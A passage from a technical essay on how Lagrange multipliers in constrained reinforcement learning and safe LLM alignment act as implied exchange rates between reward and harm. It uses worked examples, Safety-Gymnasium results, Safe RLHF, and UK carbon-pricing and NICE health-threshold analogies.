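Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only two ways. The harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe answer has reward 0 and cost 0. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and β = 1. The average cost is simply the probability of the harmful answer, and at a given λ the odds of a harmful answer against a safe one are exp(1 − λ) to 1. Setting that probability equal to τ gives

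λ = 1 + ln((1 − τ)/τ).

Without a cap, the model gives the harmful answer 73 per cent of the time, so any cap above 73 per cent has a multiplier of zero. The objective in this table is reward minus the drift penalty.

| Threshold | Multiplier | Objective | Loss compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | −0.27 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | −0.63 | 1.25 |
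| 0.001 | 7.9 | −0.68 | 1.30 |
| 0 | infinite | −0.69 | 1.31 |

At strict thresholds, each tenfold tightening adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the multiplier. The variance formula gives the same pattern. A cost that is 1 with probability τ and 0 otherwise has variance τ(1 − τ), so dλ/dτ is −1/(τ(1 − τ)). The derivative is −4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about −1,000 at a threshold of 0.001.

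The marginal rate is infinite at τ = 0, yet banning the harmful answer loses only 1.31, of which 0.07 comes from lowering the threshold from 0.01 to zero. The rate is very high over that last interval, but the interval is short and the logarithm grows slowly, so the area under the multiplier is small.

The infinite rate comes entirely from the drift penalty. An extra harmful answer always brings 1 unit of reward, which is the 1 in the formula for λ. The logarithm measures how much the drift penalty falls when the model moves slightly back towards the reference model. At a threshold of 0.001, it accounts for 6.9 of the 7.9 units. With β = 0.1, the logarithm would be weighted a tenth as much, and the multiplier at the same threshold would be 1.7. A very large multiplier on harm may therefore mean that the reference model often gives harmful answers and the developer heavily penalizes moving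 away from them.

A multiplier can be infinite only if the cap leaves no room to spare. Suppose some policy has a cost m below the threshold and an objective of R₀. Its Lagrangian is R₀ + λm. If the duality gap is zero, this cannot exceed V(τ), so

λ ≤ (V(τ) − R₀)/m.

In the two-task example at τ = 8, an agent that allows no incidents earns nothing and has 8 incidents to spare, so the multiplier is at most 104/8 = 13, and its actual value is 8. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar bound for several caps, where the sum of the multipliers is at most a constant divided by the margin by which some policy can meet all the caps. In the two-response example, the policy that never gives the harmful answer has a margin of τ. The bound rises from 4.3 at a threshold of 0.1 to 8.9 at 0.001, and no bound exists at zero. When Chittepu and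 colleagues calibrated a real model, the multiplier similarly rose from 0.6 to 17.4 shortly before the cap became impossible to meet.

The rate can be finite even when no policy has a cost strictly below the cap. In the three-policy example without a drift penalty, no policy has a cost below zero, and raising the cap from zero gains reward at a rate of 17.5.

### Measured trade-off curves

In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Spoor and colleagues measured how return varies with cost on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated safety tasks. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot must reach or interact with things while avoiding certain objects or areas. In the four velocity tasks, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant must move forward as fast as possible under a speed constraint.

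For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, using 10 random seeds for each. They trained every agent for 35 million steps and averaged its return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training. They drew the trade-off curves from these 2,000 runs, and used another 480 to compare a fixed multiplier with two rules for adjusting it during training, at two cost limits per task.

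The curves have three main shapes. On Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond it, as in the examples with diminishing returns. On Button, the slope is roughly constant, so the exchange rate hardly depends on the limit. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. The slope could not have increased again at 300 if every run had found the exact maximum of R − wC for some weight w. Incomplete training or averaging over very different seeds could explain the increase.

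The table below gives the multiplier that Spoor and colleagues estimated for each limit, at the point where average cost crossed it. The stricter and looser limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the velocity tasks. The last column shows the limits they recommend for future comparisons, which they chose to cover both steep and flatter parts of each curve.

| Task | Multiplier, stricter limit | Multiplier, looser limit | Recommended limits |
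|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | 15, 40 |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | 50, 150 |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 | 5, 400 |

The multiplier falls in all eight tasks when the limit loosens. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that the curves are concave, because a larger penalty should reduce cost whatever the shape of the curve. The training method rescales the cost gradient to the same size as the return gradient, so a multiplier of 1 gives the two equal influence and isn't a slope in return per unit of cost. Converting a multiplier to an exchange rate requires the ratio of the gradients' sizes, which changes during training. The rescaling explains how Button can have a multiplier of about 4 at a limit of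 25 while Hopper, whose returns are in the thousands, has one of about 1. Hopper's value of 0.07 lies outside the range of multipliers used to draw the curve.

The slopes are difficult to compare across tasks. Spoor and colleagues find the velocity tasks generally steeper and therefore call them more restrictive, but they attribute the difference to the scales of return and cost. Slopes at different limits within one task can be compared, and the limits they recommend rely on this comparison. They also caution that a steep region is not necessarily harder to learn.

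Variation between seeds is a more serious problem. On Ant, at a limit of 25, one of the three methods had an average return of −2,602 with a spread of ±6,697, while the other two averaged above 3,300. On Circle, the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75. An exchange rate is a difference in return divided by a difference in cost, so errors this large can obscure it. For Hopper, dividing the change in average return between the limits of 25 and 400 by the change in average cost gives about 0.001, 0.8 or 1.6 units of return per unit of cost, depending on the method. It is therefore unclear whether relaxing Hopper's limit would bring a worthwhile gain or practically none.

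Smaller experiments that vary the limit directly give even less regular results. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated hands to play the piano under four power limits, with three seeds per limit. With one algorithm, the two stricter limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With the other, loosening the limit brought no consistent gain, and the loosest limit had the lowest average accuracy. Both algorithms still exceeded the strictest limit at the end of training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) used a standard Lagrangian method to train a simulated racing agent with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, using one seed. Tightening the budget only made the agent exceed it by more, so the runs did not produce a usable trade-off curve.

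The concavity theorem concerns the best achievable policies, so these results do not contradict it. They do mean an operator cannot assume that a few training runs at nearby limits will be enough to estimate the exchange rate. An agent that exceeds its limit is not on the trade-off curve for that limit, and longer training might improve its return, its cost or both.

### Other thresholds and changes in ability

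A constraint's multiplier can change even when its own threshold stays fixed. In the two-task example with a total cap of 8 incidents, adding a cap of 5 on task B forces the agent to reduce y from 6 to 5. The agent uses the freed incident on task A, so x = 3. Any additional incidents allowed under the total cap must now be on task A, where the marginal gain is 12 − 6 = 6, so the multiplier on the total cap falls from 8 to 6.

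If the operator instead requires at least 27 points from task A, the agent needs x = 3 to earn them, which leaves y = 5. This is the same allocation as under the cap on task B, and it earns the same 102 points. But an increase in the total allowance can now go to task B, where the marginal gain is 20 − 10 = 10, so the multiplier on the total rises from 8 to 10. An additional requirement lowers the multiplier on the total when it blocks the best use of the allowance, and raises it when it forces the agent to use part of the allowance on something less valuable.

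For two average costs in the KL-regularised problem, the direction depends on whether the costs occur together. If both caps are active, the same argument that gave the variance formula gives

∂λ₁/∂τ₂ = β · Cov / (Var₁ · Var₂ − Cov²),

where Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of the two costs among responses to the same prompt, Cov is their covariance, and all three are averages over prompts. Suppose the same responses tend to be both rude and dangerous. The covariance is positive, so tightening the cap on rudeness lowers the multiplier on danger, because it already removes many dangerous responses. If the less rude responses tend to be more dangerous, tightening the cap on rudeness raises the multiplier on danger.

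The trade-off curve depends on the agent's ability and training method as well as on the task. When Spoor and colleagues repeated the Circle experiment with a different learning algorithm, using 15 multipliers and 5 seeds, they obtained a less favourable curve. An operator who keeps the same limit after changing the algorithm may therefore get a different exchange rate.

If an agent becomes better at earning points and earns twice as many for any number of incidents, the multiplier doubles at every threshold. Becoming safer has a less obvious effect. Suppose a new version of the agent in the two-task example can do exactly the same work with half as many incidents. A threshold of τ now allows work that used to cause 2τ incidents, so

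V(τ) = 136 − (16 − 2τ)²/2 and λ = 2(16 − 2τ), for τ from 2 to 8.

At a threshold of 8, the safety improvement lowers the multiplier from 8 to 0, since the agent can now do everything it wants within the cap. At a threshold of 4, it raises the multiplier from 12 to 16, because each permitted incident supports twice as much work as before and the cap still prevents plenty of profitable work. The improvement leaves the exchange rate unchanged at a threshold of 5⅓, lowers it at looser caps, and raises it at tighter ones.

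## What a chosen threshold implies about values

If the agent in the two-task example earns twice as many points at every number of incidents, the multiplier at a limit of 8 rises from 8 to 16. The operator hasn't changed the limit and may not mind incidents any more than before. The multiplier therefore isn't simply the operator's opinion of what an incident is worth.

A system optimised under a threshold τ acts as if it traded harm against the objective at a rate of λ(τ), the multiplier at that threshold. This follows from the mathematics under conditions that sometimes fail. The separate claim that the person who chose the threshold would accept the same rate also requires that person to have known the trade-off curve when choosing.

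### Acting as if harm had a price

When the duality gap is zero, the best choice under a cap also maximises R − λC. An agent limited to 8 incidents and an agent that loses 8 points per incident therefore both choose x = 2 and y = 6, and an observer could not tell them apart by their choices.

The multiplier also predicts which new jobs the capped agent will accept. Suppose it can earn 0.9 points from an extra job that causes 0.1 incidents per thousand runs. To stay within the cap, it must give up 0.1 incidents elsewhere, which loses 0.805 points, so it takes the job. It would turn down the same job for 0.7 points. It accepts small jobs that earn more than about 8 points per incident and refuses the rest, even if nobody has explicitly considered that rate.

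All this holds only if the agent has optimised and the gap is zero. If the limit has slack, as a limit of 20 does, the agent gives incidents no weight, however much the operator dislikes them.

The equivalence also holds only for a given set of payoffs. If all payoffs double, the capped agent still causes 8 incidents, while the agent that pays a fixed fine of 8 moves to x = 4 and y = 8, causing 12.

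### Inferring a price from a menu

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose when they know the alternatives, an approach called revealed preference. Suppose the operator sees that limits of 7, 8 and 9 incidents would earn 95.5, 104 and 111.5 points, and picks 8. Let p be the number of points the operator would give up to avoid one incident. Preferring 8 to 7 means that

104 − 8p ≥ 95.5 − 7p, so p ≤ 8.5.

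Preferring 8 to 9 means that

104 − 8p ≥ 111.5 − 9p, so p ≥ 7.5.

The choice implies a price between 7.5 and 8.5 points per incident. A menu with more widely spaced options would imply less.

| Limits on the menu | Price implied by choosing 8 |
|---|---|
| 0, 8, 16 | 4 to 13 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 6 to 10 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| 7.9, 8, 8.1 | 7.95 to 8.05 |

As the options get closer together, the range shrinks towards the multiplier. The calculation assumes that every incident matters equally to the operator. Without that assumption, choosing 8 over 7 and 9 shows only that avoiding the eighth incident is worth at most 8.5 points to the operator and avoiding the ninth is worth at least 7.5.

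The price implied by the operator's choice depends on the options as the operator saw them, which may have been wrong. If a faulty forecast had given scores of 99, 104 and 107, choosing a limit of 8 would imply a price between 3 and 5, but the agent trained under that limit would still act on a price of 8.

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers often choose a threshold without seeing the available trade-offs. A designer who sets a threshold before training cannot know what exchange rate between return and harm it will imply, just as a designer cannot work out the right weight before training, as Ray and colleagues point out. If the threshold is also arbitrary, as Spoor and colleagues say it often is, it is not evidence of how the designer would trade return against harm. A designer who trains under several thresholds and keeps one has made a more informative choice, though only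 among the thresholds they tried.

A threshold chosen by a group may also not reflect any member's values. Suppose three board members would give up 2, 3 and 10 points to avoid an incident. Their preferred limits are 14, 13 and 6. If they settle on the average limit, 11, the agent will give up 5 points to avoid an incident, a rate that none of them holds. A majority vote would more likely produce a limit of 13 and a rate of 3 points.

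### A threshold chosen from measured results

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, chose a threshold after trying several. They fine-tune a language model to be helpful while limiting the average harmfulness of its responses. One version of their method adjusts the multiplier for 20 steps during training, starting from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. They ran this version under four thresholds and scored the results on a set of safety-related test questions.

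| Threshold | Average cost | Average reward | Reward gained per unit of cost, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 | |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 | 3.84 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 | 5.42 |

Du and colleagues report harmlessness, which is the cost with its sign reversed. They used one cost model in training and another for these scores, so the first two columns are in different units. An average cost of 3.05 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model exceeded its threshold of 1.495.

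They settled on 1.495 "to achieve a good helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off", but the menu argument gives no consistent price for this choice. Preferring 1.495 to 1.4 implies a price of at most 0.43 units of reward per unit of cost, while preferring it to 1.5 implies at least 3.84. Someone with a constant price above 1.73 would choose 1.4, and someone with a lower one would choose 1.6. At 1.73 those two tie for first, and 1.495 comes last of the four thresholds.

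One possible explanation is that Du and colleagues care little about harm up to an average cost of about 3, and at least nine times as much about harm beyond it. A change at that point would be odd, because cost models of this kind tend to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

A more likely explanation is that the four models are not on the trade-off curve. Reward changed more than twice as much when the threshold rose from 1.495 to 1.5 as when it rose from 1.4 to 1.495. Short training or chance could easily produce such a pattern. Du and colleagues also used the same questions and scoring models to test a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 3. It had an average reward of 0.14 and an average cost of −10.60, better on both measures than three of the four models in the table, including the one they chose. If another available model is better on both reward and cost,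 the chosen model is not the best choice at any exchange rate between them, so even the as-if claim fails here.

Du and colleagues may have based their view that the trade-off was good on other evidence. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version with the adjustable multiplier did significantly better than a rival method, while the fixed-multiplier version only matched it. If they relied on those judgements, the exchange rate implied by their choice would be in GPT-4's units, and readers could not work it out from the reward and cost scores.

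### Equal limits and unequal prices

Capping incidents at 4 on each task values them unequally, because the multiplier is 4 points per incident on task A and 12 on task B. If the caps expressed the operator's valuation of incidents, the operator would be willing to give up three times as many points to avoid an incident on B as on A. That is inconsistent if an incident does the same harm on either task, and it lowers the score. The equal caps earn 96 points, while caps of 2 on A and 6 on B allow the same total of 8 incidents, give both tasks a multiplier of 8, and earn 104 points. A common multiplier of about 8.9 would earn the same 96 points as the equal caps with only 7.06 incidents.

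An operator can have good reasons to accept unequal prices. If an incident on task B does three times as much harm, caps of 4 and 4 imply the same price, 4 points, for each unit of harm. The operator may also think they owe users of both tasks the same protection, and accept losing 8 points to provide it. Multipliers can show that two limits have different prices, but to decide whether this is a mistake, the operator needs to know how harmful the incidents are and who suffers them.

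The same thing happens when one tolerance applies to many prompts. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, want language models to keep expressing a range of reasonable perspectives on questions where people disagree. For each such prompt, the developer sets a target mix of perspectives and a tolerance, which caps the KL divergence between the model's mix and the target. Training then maximises reward minus the usual drift penalty while keeping this divergence within the tolerance. Dierking and colleagues note that the penalty weight equivalent to a given tolerance may depend on the prompt.

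The formula for the best mix lets us calculate the differences. Suppose there are two perspectives and the target is half each. The cap divides the logarithm of the odds that training would otherwise produce between them by 1 + μ/β, where μ is the multiplier on the tolerance and β is the weight on drift. Let β = 1 and the tolerance allow a split no more uneven than 60 to 40.

| Split without the cap | Split with the cap | Multiplier |
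|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 | 0 |
| 70 to 30 | 60 to 40 | 1.1 |
| 90 to 10 | 60 to 40 | 4.4 |

The developer applies one rule to all three prompts, but at the margin the rule gives up four times as much reward, net of drift, on the third prompt as on the second. For training a single model, Dierking and colleagues propose an objective with the same penalty weight on every prompt. The exchange rate is then the same for all prompts, while the departure from the target varies. With a weight of 1.1, the third prompt would end up at about 74 to 26.

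The developer is also meant to choose the target mix independently of the reward. A developer who does this has not weighed diversity against the reward it displaces, so the multipliers of 1.1 and 4.4 are not evidence that the developer values diversity more on one prompt than on the other.

### Carbon budgets and carbon values

British climate policy includes a cap and an official price derived from it. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets carbon budgets, which its *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* describes as five-year caps on emissions. When departments assess a policy, they multiply its effect on emissions by a carbon value in pounds per tonne.

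The UK government used to value carbon emissions by estimating the damage they cause, and called the result the Shadow Price of Carbon. The government's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) replaced it with a value based on the cost of the reductions needed to meet the emissions targets. Despite the old value's name, only the new one is a shadow price in the sense of the earlier sections, since it measures the marginal cost of keeping to a cap.

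According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025), the central carbon value for 2025 is £273 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, in 2022 prices. It rises to £398 by 2050. Departments test their results over a range of 50 per cent either side, about £137 to £410 for 2025. The committee explains that the government prefers abatement costs to damage estimates partly because those estimates are so uncertain.

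A common carbon value works like the planner's charge of 8 points per incident. At least on the central figure, a department that can save a tonne for £200 should do so, and one that would have to spend £350 should leave the reduction to somebody else. The Regulatory Policy Committee adds that common values stop departments from implicitly valuing emissions differently. The separate caps on tasks A and B had the same kind of inconsistency.

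The £273 figure is an estimate of the cost of the most expensive reduction needed to meet the targets. The committee also defines a carbon value as the monetary value that society places on a tonne of emissions, but its method doesn't establish that. If low-carbon heating became much cheaper, the figure would fall, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide would do the same damage and people might be just as worried about it. Similarly, the figure rises to £398 because the cheapest reductions come first.

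We can read £273 as society's valuation only if we assume that the people who set the targets knew roughly what the last tonne would cost and thought it worth paying. That isn't far-fetched, since the government publishes its cost estimates, but the estimates have a wide range and ministers tend to give other reasons for the caps. In June 2026 the government proposed a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038–42. Argus Media's *UK government aims for GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026) reports that the government called the goal "science-led", followed the recommendation of its independent advisers and cited the Paris Agreement's temperature target, none of which involves a price per tonne.

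### The price of health in the NHS

In health policy, the government sets the price as well as the cap. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, NICE, assesses whether new medicines are good value for the National Health Service in England. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which combine how long patients live with how well they live. NICE now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* calls the change the first increase in 20 years. (OHE is the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation.)

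NICE uses "threshold" to mean a price, while the limit on the quantity, τ, is the health service's budget. The multiplier on the budget is the health that one more pound would produce, and its inverse is the number of pounds needed to produce one more QALY. That number depends on what hospitals and clinics would do with slightly more or less money, so no minister can set it directly.

The two prices need not match. Suppose the health service could produce an extra QALY for £15,000, an invented figure. If it pays for a medicine at £30,000 per QALY, every QALY the patients gain uses money that would have produced two elsewhere. Whether NICE's threshold increases or reduces the population's total health therefore depends on the marginal return to the rest of the budget, which the threshold does not measure.

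The government sets the overall budget and, under the new arrangements, can direct NICE on its thresholds. According to NICE, the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy", so part of the higher price is for something other than patients' health. The range of £25,000 to £35,000 is therefore not a direct measure of how much the government values a QALY, and the increase does not show that it has come to value one more.

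The single valuation is also doubtful because NICE's decisions imply different values of health depending on the disease, the type of treatment and the date. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It attributes the higher threshold to the difficulty of developing and testing medicines for very few patients, and does not claim that a year of those patients' lives is worth up to ten times as much. The increase in the standard threshold initially applied only to technology appraisals, which cover medicines and some other health technologies, while the rest of NICE's guidance kept the old range. NICE also does not routinely reconsider past rejections. Unless the manufacturer obtains a new appraisal, a medicine rejected under the old range can stay unfunded while NICE approves a new one with the same cost per QALY.

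### Duties, legal limits and saturation

A threshold may not reveal the chooser's values if they didn't know the exchange rate or had several goals. A more basic objection is that many limits were never meant as valuations. An operator may allow 8 incidents because the law does, because they believe they have a duty to go no higher, or because they think a lower limit would make nobody safer. The multiplier then measures the marginal cost of complying, so it rises when compliance becomes more expensive.

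It is possible to state what the multiplier still implies in such cases. Let D(C) be the harm that the operator attributes to C incidents, measured in points. An operator who knows the trade-off curve chooses τ to make V(τ) − D(τ) as large as possible. If 8 is the best choice, a slightly looser limit must add at least as much harm as it gains in points, and a slightly stricter one must lose at least as many points as it prevents in harm. So, at the chosen τ,

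slope of D just below τ ≤ λ ≤ slope of D just above τ.

If harm increases smoothly, the two slopes both equal λ, so the multiplier is the operator's valuation. If D has a kink at the threshold, the multiplier only has to lie between the two slopes.

The saturation point that Ray and colleagues use to justify caps is a kink of this kind. Suppose the first 8 incidents do no harm that matters and each later one does harm worth h points. The operator will choose a limit of 8 whenever h is at least 8, so a multiplier of 8 is compatible with an h of 80. The multiplier also overstates the harm of incidents below the limit, which is zero to the operator. A strict duty or a law that the operator would never break corresponds to an infinite h.

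Ray and colleagues' method of ranking agents only partly fits this picture. They rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it, whatever their returns. But when two agents both respect the limit and earn the same return, Ray and colleagues prefer the one with the lower average cost over all of training. They would have no reason for that preference if harm below the limit did not matter. Their ranking gives no rate at which a higher return could make up for a higher cost. If two agents respect the limit and one has the higher return but the other has the lower cost, neither ranks above the other.

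A series of threshold choices, unlike a single choice, can show whether the operator has a constant exchange rate between points and incidents, a saturation point or a duty, because the three lead to different limits when the trade-off changes. The table uses the two changes in ability from the previous section, one doubling the points for any number of incidents and the other halving the incidents caused by the same work.

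| Operator's view of incidents | Original agent | Points doubled | Incidents halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does 8 points of harm | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Each above 8 does 10 points of harm | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| There must never be more than 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this example, an operator who is always willing to give up as much as 8 points to lower the limit by one should tighten it from 8 to 6 when the agent becomes safer. Going from 8 to 7 now loses only 2 points and going from 7 to 6 loses 6, but going from 6 to 5 would lose 10. An operator who leaves the limit at 8 through several upgrades may be following a duty, or may never have looked at the trade-off again.

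Duties also change how we should judge unequal multipliers. Ray and colleagues suggest that a learned rule against striking people should remain useful whatever a robot is building. If a factory keeps the same limit on collisions when it switches from cheap products to expensive ones, the multiplier will probably rise. Somebody who puts a fixed price on injuries should find that inconsistent, but not somebody who thinks workers are entitled to a certain level of safety regardless of what the products are worth.

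Even so, a limit based on a law or a duty can reveal something about values. Take an operator who chooses 8 from the menu of 7, 8 and 9 because the law forbids more. Refusing 9 shows that they would rather lose 7.5 points than break the law, perhaps because they fear a fine. But the law also allowed 7, and they didn't choose it, so avoiding the eighth incident was worth at most 8.5 points to them. If a company sits exactly at a legal limit and knows how much a stricter limit would reduce its objective, its choice therefore reveals a maximum for how much it values preventing further harm, but no minimum.

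A limit above zero also makes it harder to claim that harm cannot be traded at all. An operator who could have insisted on no incidents but allowed 8 in return for 104 points judged the harm from those 8 to be worth at most 104 points, or 13 each on average. Standards of reasonable care usually take into account how burdensome more care would be. If the operator defends the limit by saying that nobody owes the public perfection and that 8 incidents is what reasonable care can achieve, and their standard is of this kind, then they have adopted the exchange rate between harm and effort chosen by whoever wrote it.

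The as-if claim holds whatever the reason for the limit. If the limit applies to an average, the agent will still allow an incident wherever doing so earns more than λ points, and will compensate by being more careful elsewhere. An operator who believes that certain harms must never be exchanged for reward needs a different kind of constraint, such as the requirement in the first formulation of Safe RLHF that every response be harmless.

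## Finding the multiplier in training and reading it afterwards

A planner who penalizes two managers 8 points per incident can leave everything else to them, but someone has to find the right penalty first. Training algorithms find it by trial and error, raising the penalty when the agent exceeds its limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. The final penalty equals the exchange rate only if training has settled and the code has not rescaled reward or cost.

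### The primal-dual loop

The standard method alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current λ, using R − λC as the objective, and then changes λ in proportion to the excess cost:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − τ)),

where η is a step size. Optimisers call the policy's choices primal variables and λ the dual variable, so the method is called primal-dual. The second step moves λ downhill on the dual function, whose slope is τ − C. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the resulting λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

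In the two-task example, the best policy for any λ up to 12 causes 16 − λ incidents. Suppose the threshold is 8, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.5. The agent first causes 16 incidents, 8 too many, so λ rises by 4. It then causes 12 incidents and λ rises to 6, then 10 incidents and λ rises to 7. Each update halves the distance between λ and 8.

With a step size of 2, λ jumps from 0 to 16, where the agent abandons task A and accepts only 2 incidents on task B. λ then falls to 4, rises to 12, falls to 4 again and never settles.

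| Step size | Successive multipliers | Last value | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5, … | close to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0, 16, 4, 12, 4, 12, … | 4 or 12 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 0, 20, 0, 20, … | 0 or 20 | 10 |

When λ cycles between 4 and 12, its last value is 4 too low or 4 too high, but its average of 8 is correct. The agent also averages 8 incidents per round, alternating between 12 and 4. It scores 128 and 64 in those rounds, so it averages 96 points instead of the 104 it would score with 8 incidents every round.

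The average cost approaches the limit as long as λ stays bounded. Each update raises λ by at least η(C − τ), so after T updates the average excess is at most the total rise in λ divided by ηT. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) credits Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009) with the general result that the running average's constraint violation shrinks at a rate of 1/T.

That guarantee covers the cost but not the multiplier. With a step size of 2.5, the agent alternates between 16 incidents and none, which averages 8, yet the average multiplier is 10. Once λ passes 12, the agent has given up task A, so each further unit of λ prevents only half as many incidents. λ therefore has to rise further above 8 than it falls below it. Averaging λ is accurate when its swings are small enough that cost changes with λ at a roughly constant rate.

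The right step size η depends on how fast the cost falls as λ rises. If raising λ by one unit lowers the cost by s, then near the solution each update multiplies the distance from the correct λ by 1 − ηs, so the loop converges only if ηs is below 2. In the two-task example, s is 1. With a drift penalty, the variance formula gives s as the average variance of cost divided by β, so a developer who reduces β may also need to reduce η.

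At a kink, where several multipliers are valid, the one the loop finds depends on where it starts. In the three-policy example with a limit of 0.4, a loop with small steps that starts at 0 stops just above 5, because the operator then switches from the reckless policy to the moderate one and the cost equals the limit. A loop that starts at 30 stops just below 17.5. The rate for loosening the limit is 5 and the rate for tightening it is 17.5, so running the loop from a low start and a high start recovers both. With noisy cost estimates, λ could drift anywhere between them while the cost stayed the same.

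### PID control

In practice the policy rarely reaches its optimum before λ changes again. Most training code improves the policy a little on one batch of experience, then updates λ. The policy then lags behind λ, and both can oscillate even with a small step size.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control problem. A thermostat that adjusted its heating according to the accumulated error in temperature would behave much like the primal-dual loop, because λ is the running total of past excess costs. Engineers call this integral control and know that it tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is rising:

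λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the current excess C − τ, I is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The developer chooses the K constants, and setting K_P and K_D to zero reduces this to the ordinary loop.

The two-task example shows how the proportional term helps. Suppose the agent changes x and y continuously, at speeds equal to their marginal gains minus λ, and let u be the excess number of incidents. Without the derivative term, u follows the equation

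u″ + (2 + 2K_P)u′ + 2K_I·u = 0,

which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The 2 in the friction term comes from the diminishing returns of the tasks, and the proportional term adds 2K_P to it. With K_I = 2 and no proportional term, the number of incidents oscillates around 8. Setting K_P to 1 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

During an oscillation, the moment when the agent exactly meets its limit is a bad time to read λ. Integral control keeps raising λ while the agent exceeds its limit, so λ peaks just as the excess disappears. If the agent starts from its unconstrained optimum with K_I = 2 and K_P = 0, λ is 10.4 when the agent first gets down to 8 incidents. A developer who saved that version because it met the limit would record an exchange rate 30 per cent too high.

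When training converges, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so the multiplier equals the integral term. The integral term also makes the agent meet the limit. With proportional control alone and K_P = 1, a fully optimised agent in the two-task example would settle at λ = 4 and 12 incidents, because λ could stay positive only if incidents stayed above the limit.

If the derivative term is in use, the integral term alone underestimates the multiplier in a noisy run. The derivative term counts increases in cost and ignores decreases, so noise keeps its average above zero, and the integral settles lower to compensate. The policy responds to the full λ, so that is the value to average.

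Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments under the ordinary loop. In a difficult task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations at four cost limits. A smooth cost curve doesn't prove that the multiplier is smooth, because a large K_I also kept the cost steady by swinging λ between extremes, which lowered the return.

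Large swings in the multiplier λ can also disrupt learning. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) minimises a cost while requiring a minimum reward, so its multiplier measures cost per unit of reward. The agent cannot meet the requirement until it has learned the task, and λ keeps growing in the meantime. According to the paper, many reinforcement-learning methods become unstable when λ grows or swings this much.

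### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF applied the primal-dual loop to language models in 2023. Starting from Alpaca-7B, Dai and colleagues trained three successive models called Beaver, alternately updating the language model and λ. They estimated the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores. The limit on that average was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

Crowdworkers judged 53 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the third Beaver model's. The loop was only one cause of the drop, because between rounds Dai and colleagues also collected new judgements, retrained the reward and cost models, and added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

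The Safe RLHF paper tested the loop more directly by training models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. If the loop had settled and the duality gap were zero, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should have done equally well. The best weight may have been between those tested, or varying λ may have helped the model learn. Implementation details could also matter, and several affect what λ means.

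Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ by an amount proportional to λ. With their first-round settings and an average cost 1 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 0.01 but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0001. Once λ has fallen, it can therefore take a very long time to recover. It can also never reach zero, so a small positive value at the end of training may mean that the limit has slack.

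They also divide the KL penalty equally between reward and cost before combining them. Writing r and c for the two scores, the combined objective is

(r − β/2 · KL) − λ(c + β/2 · KL) = r − λc − β(1 + λ)/2 · KL.

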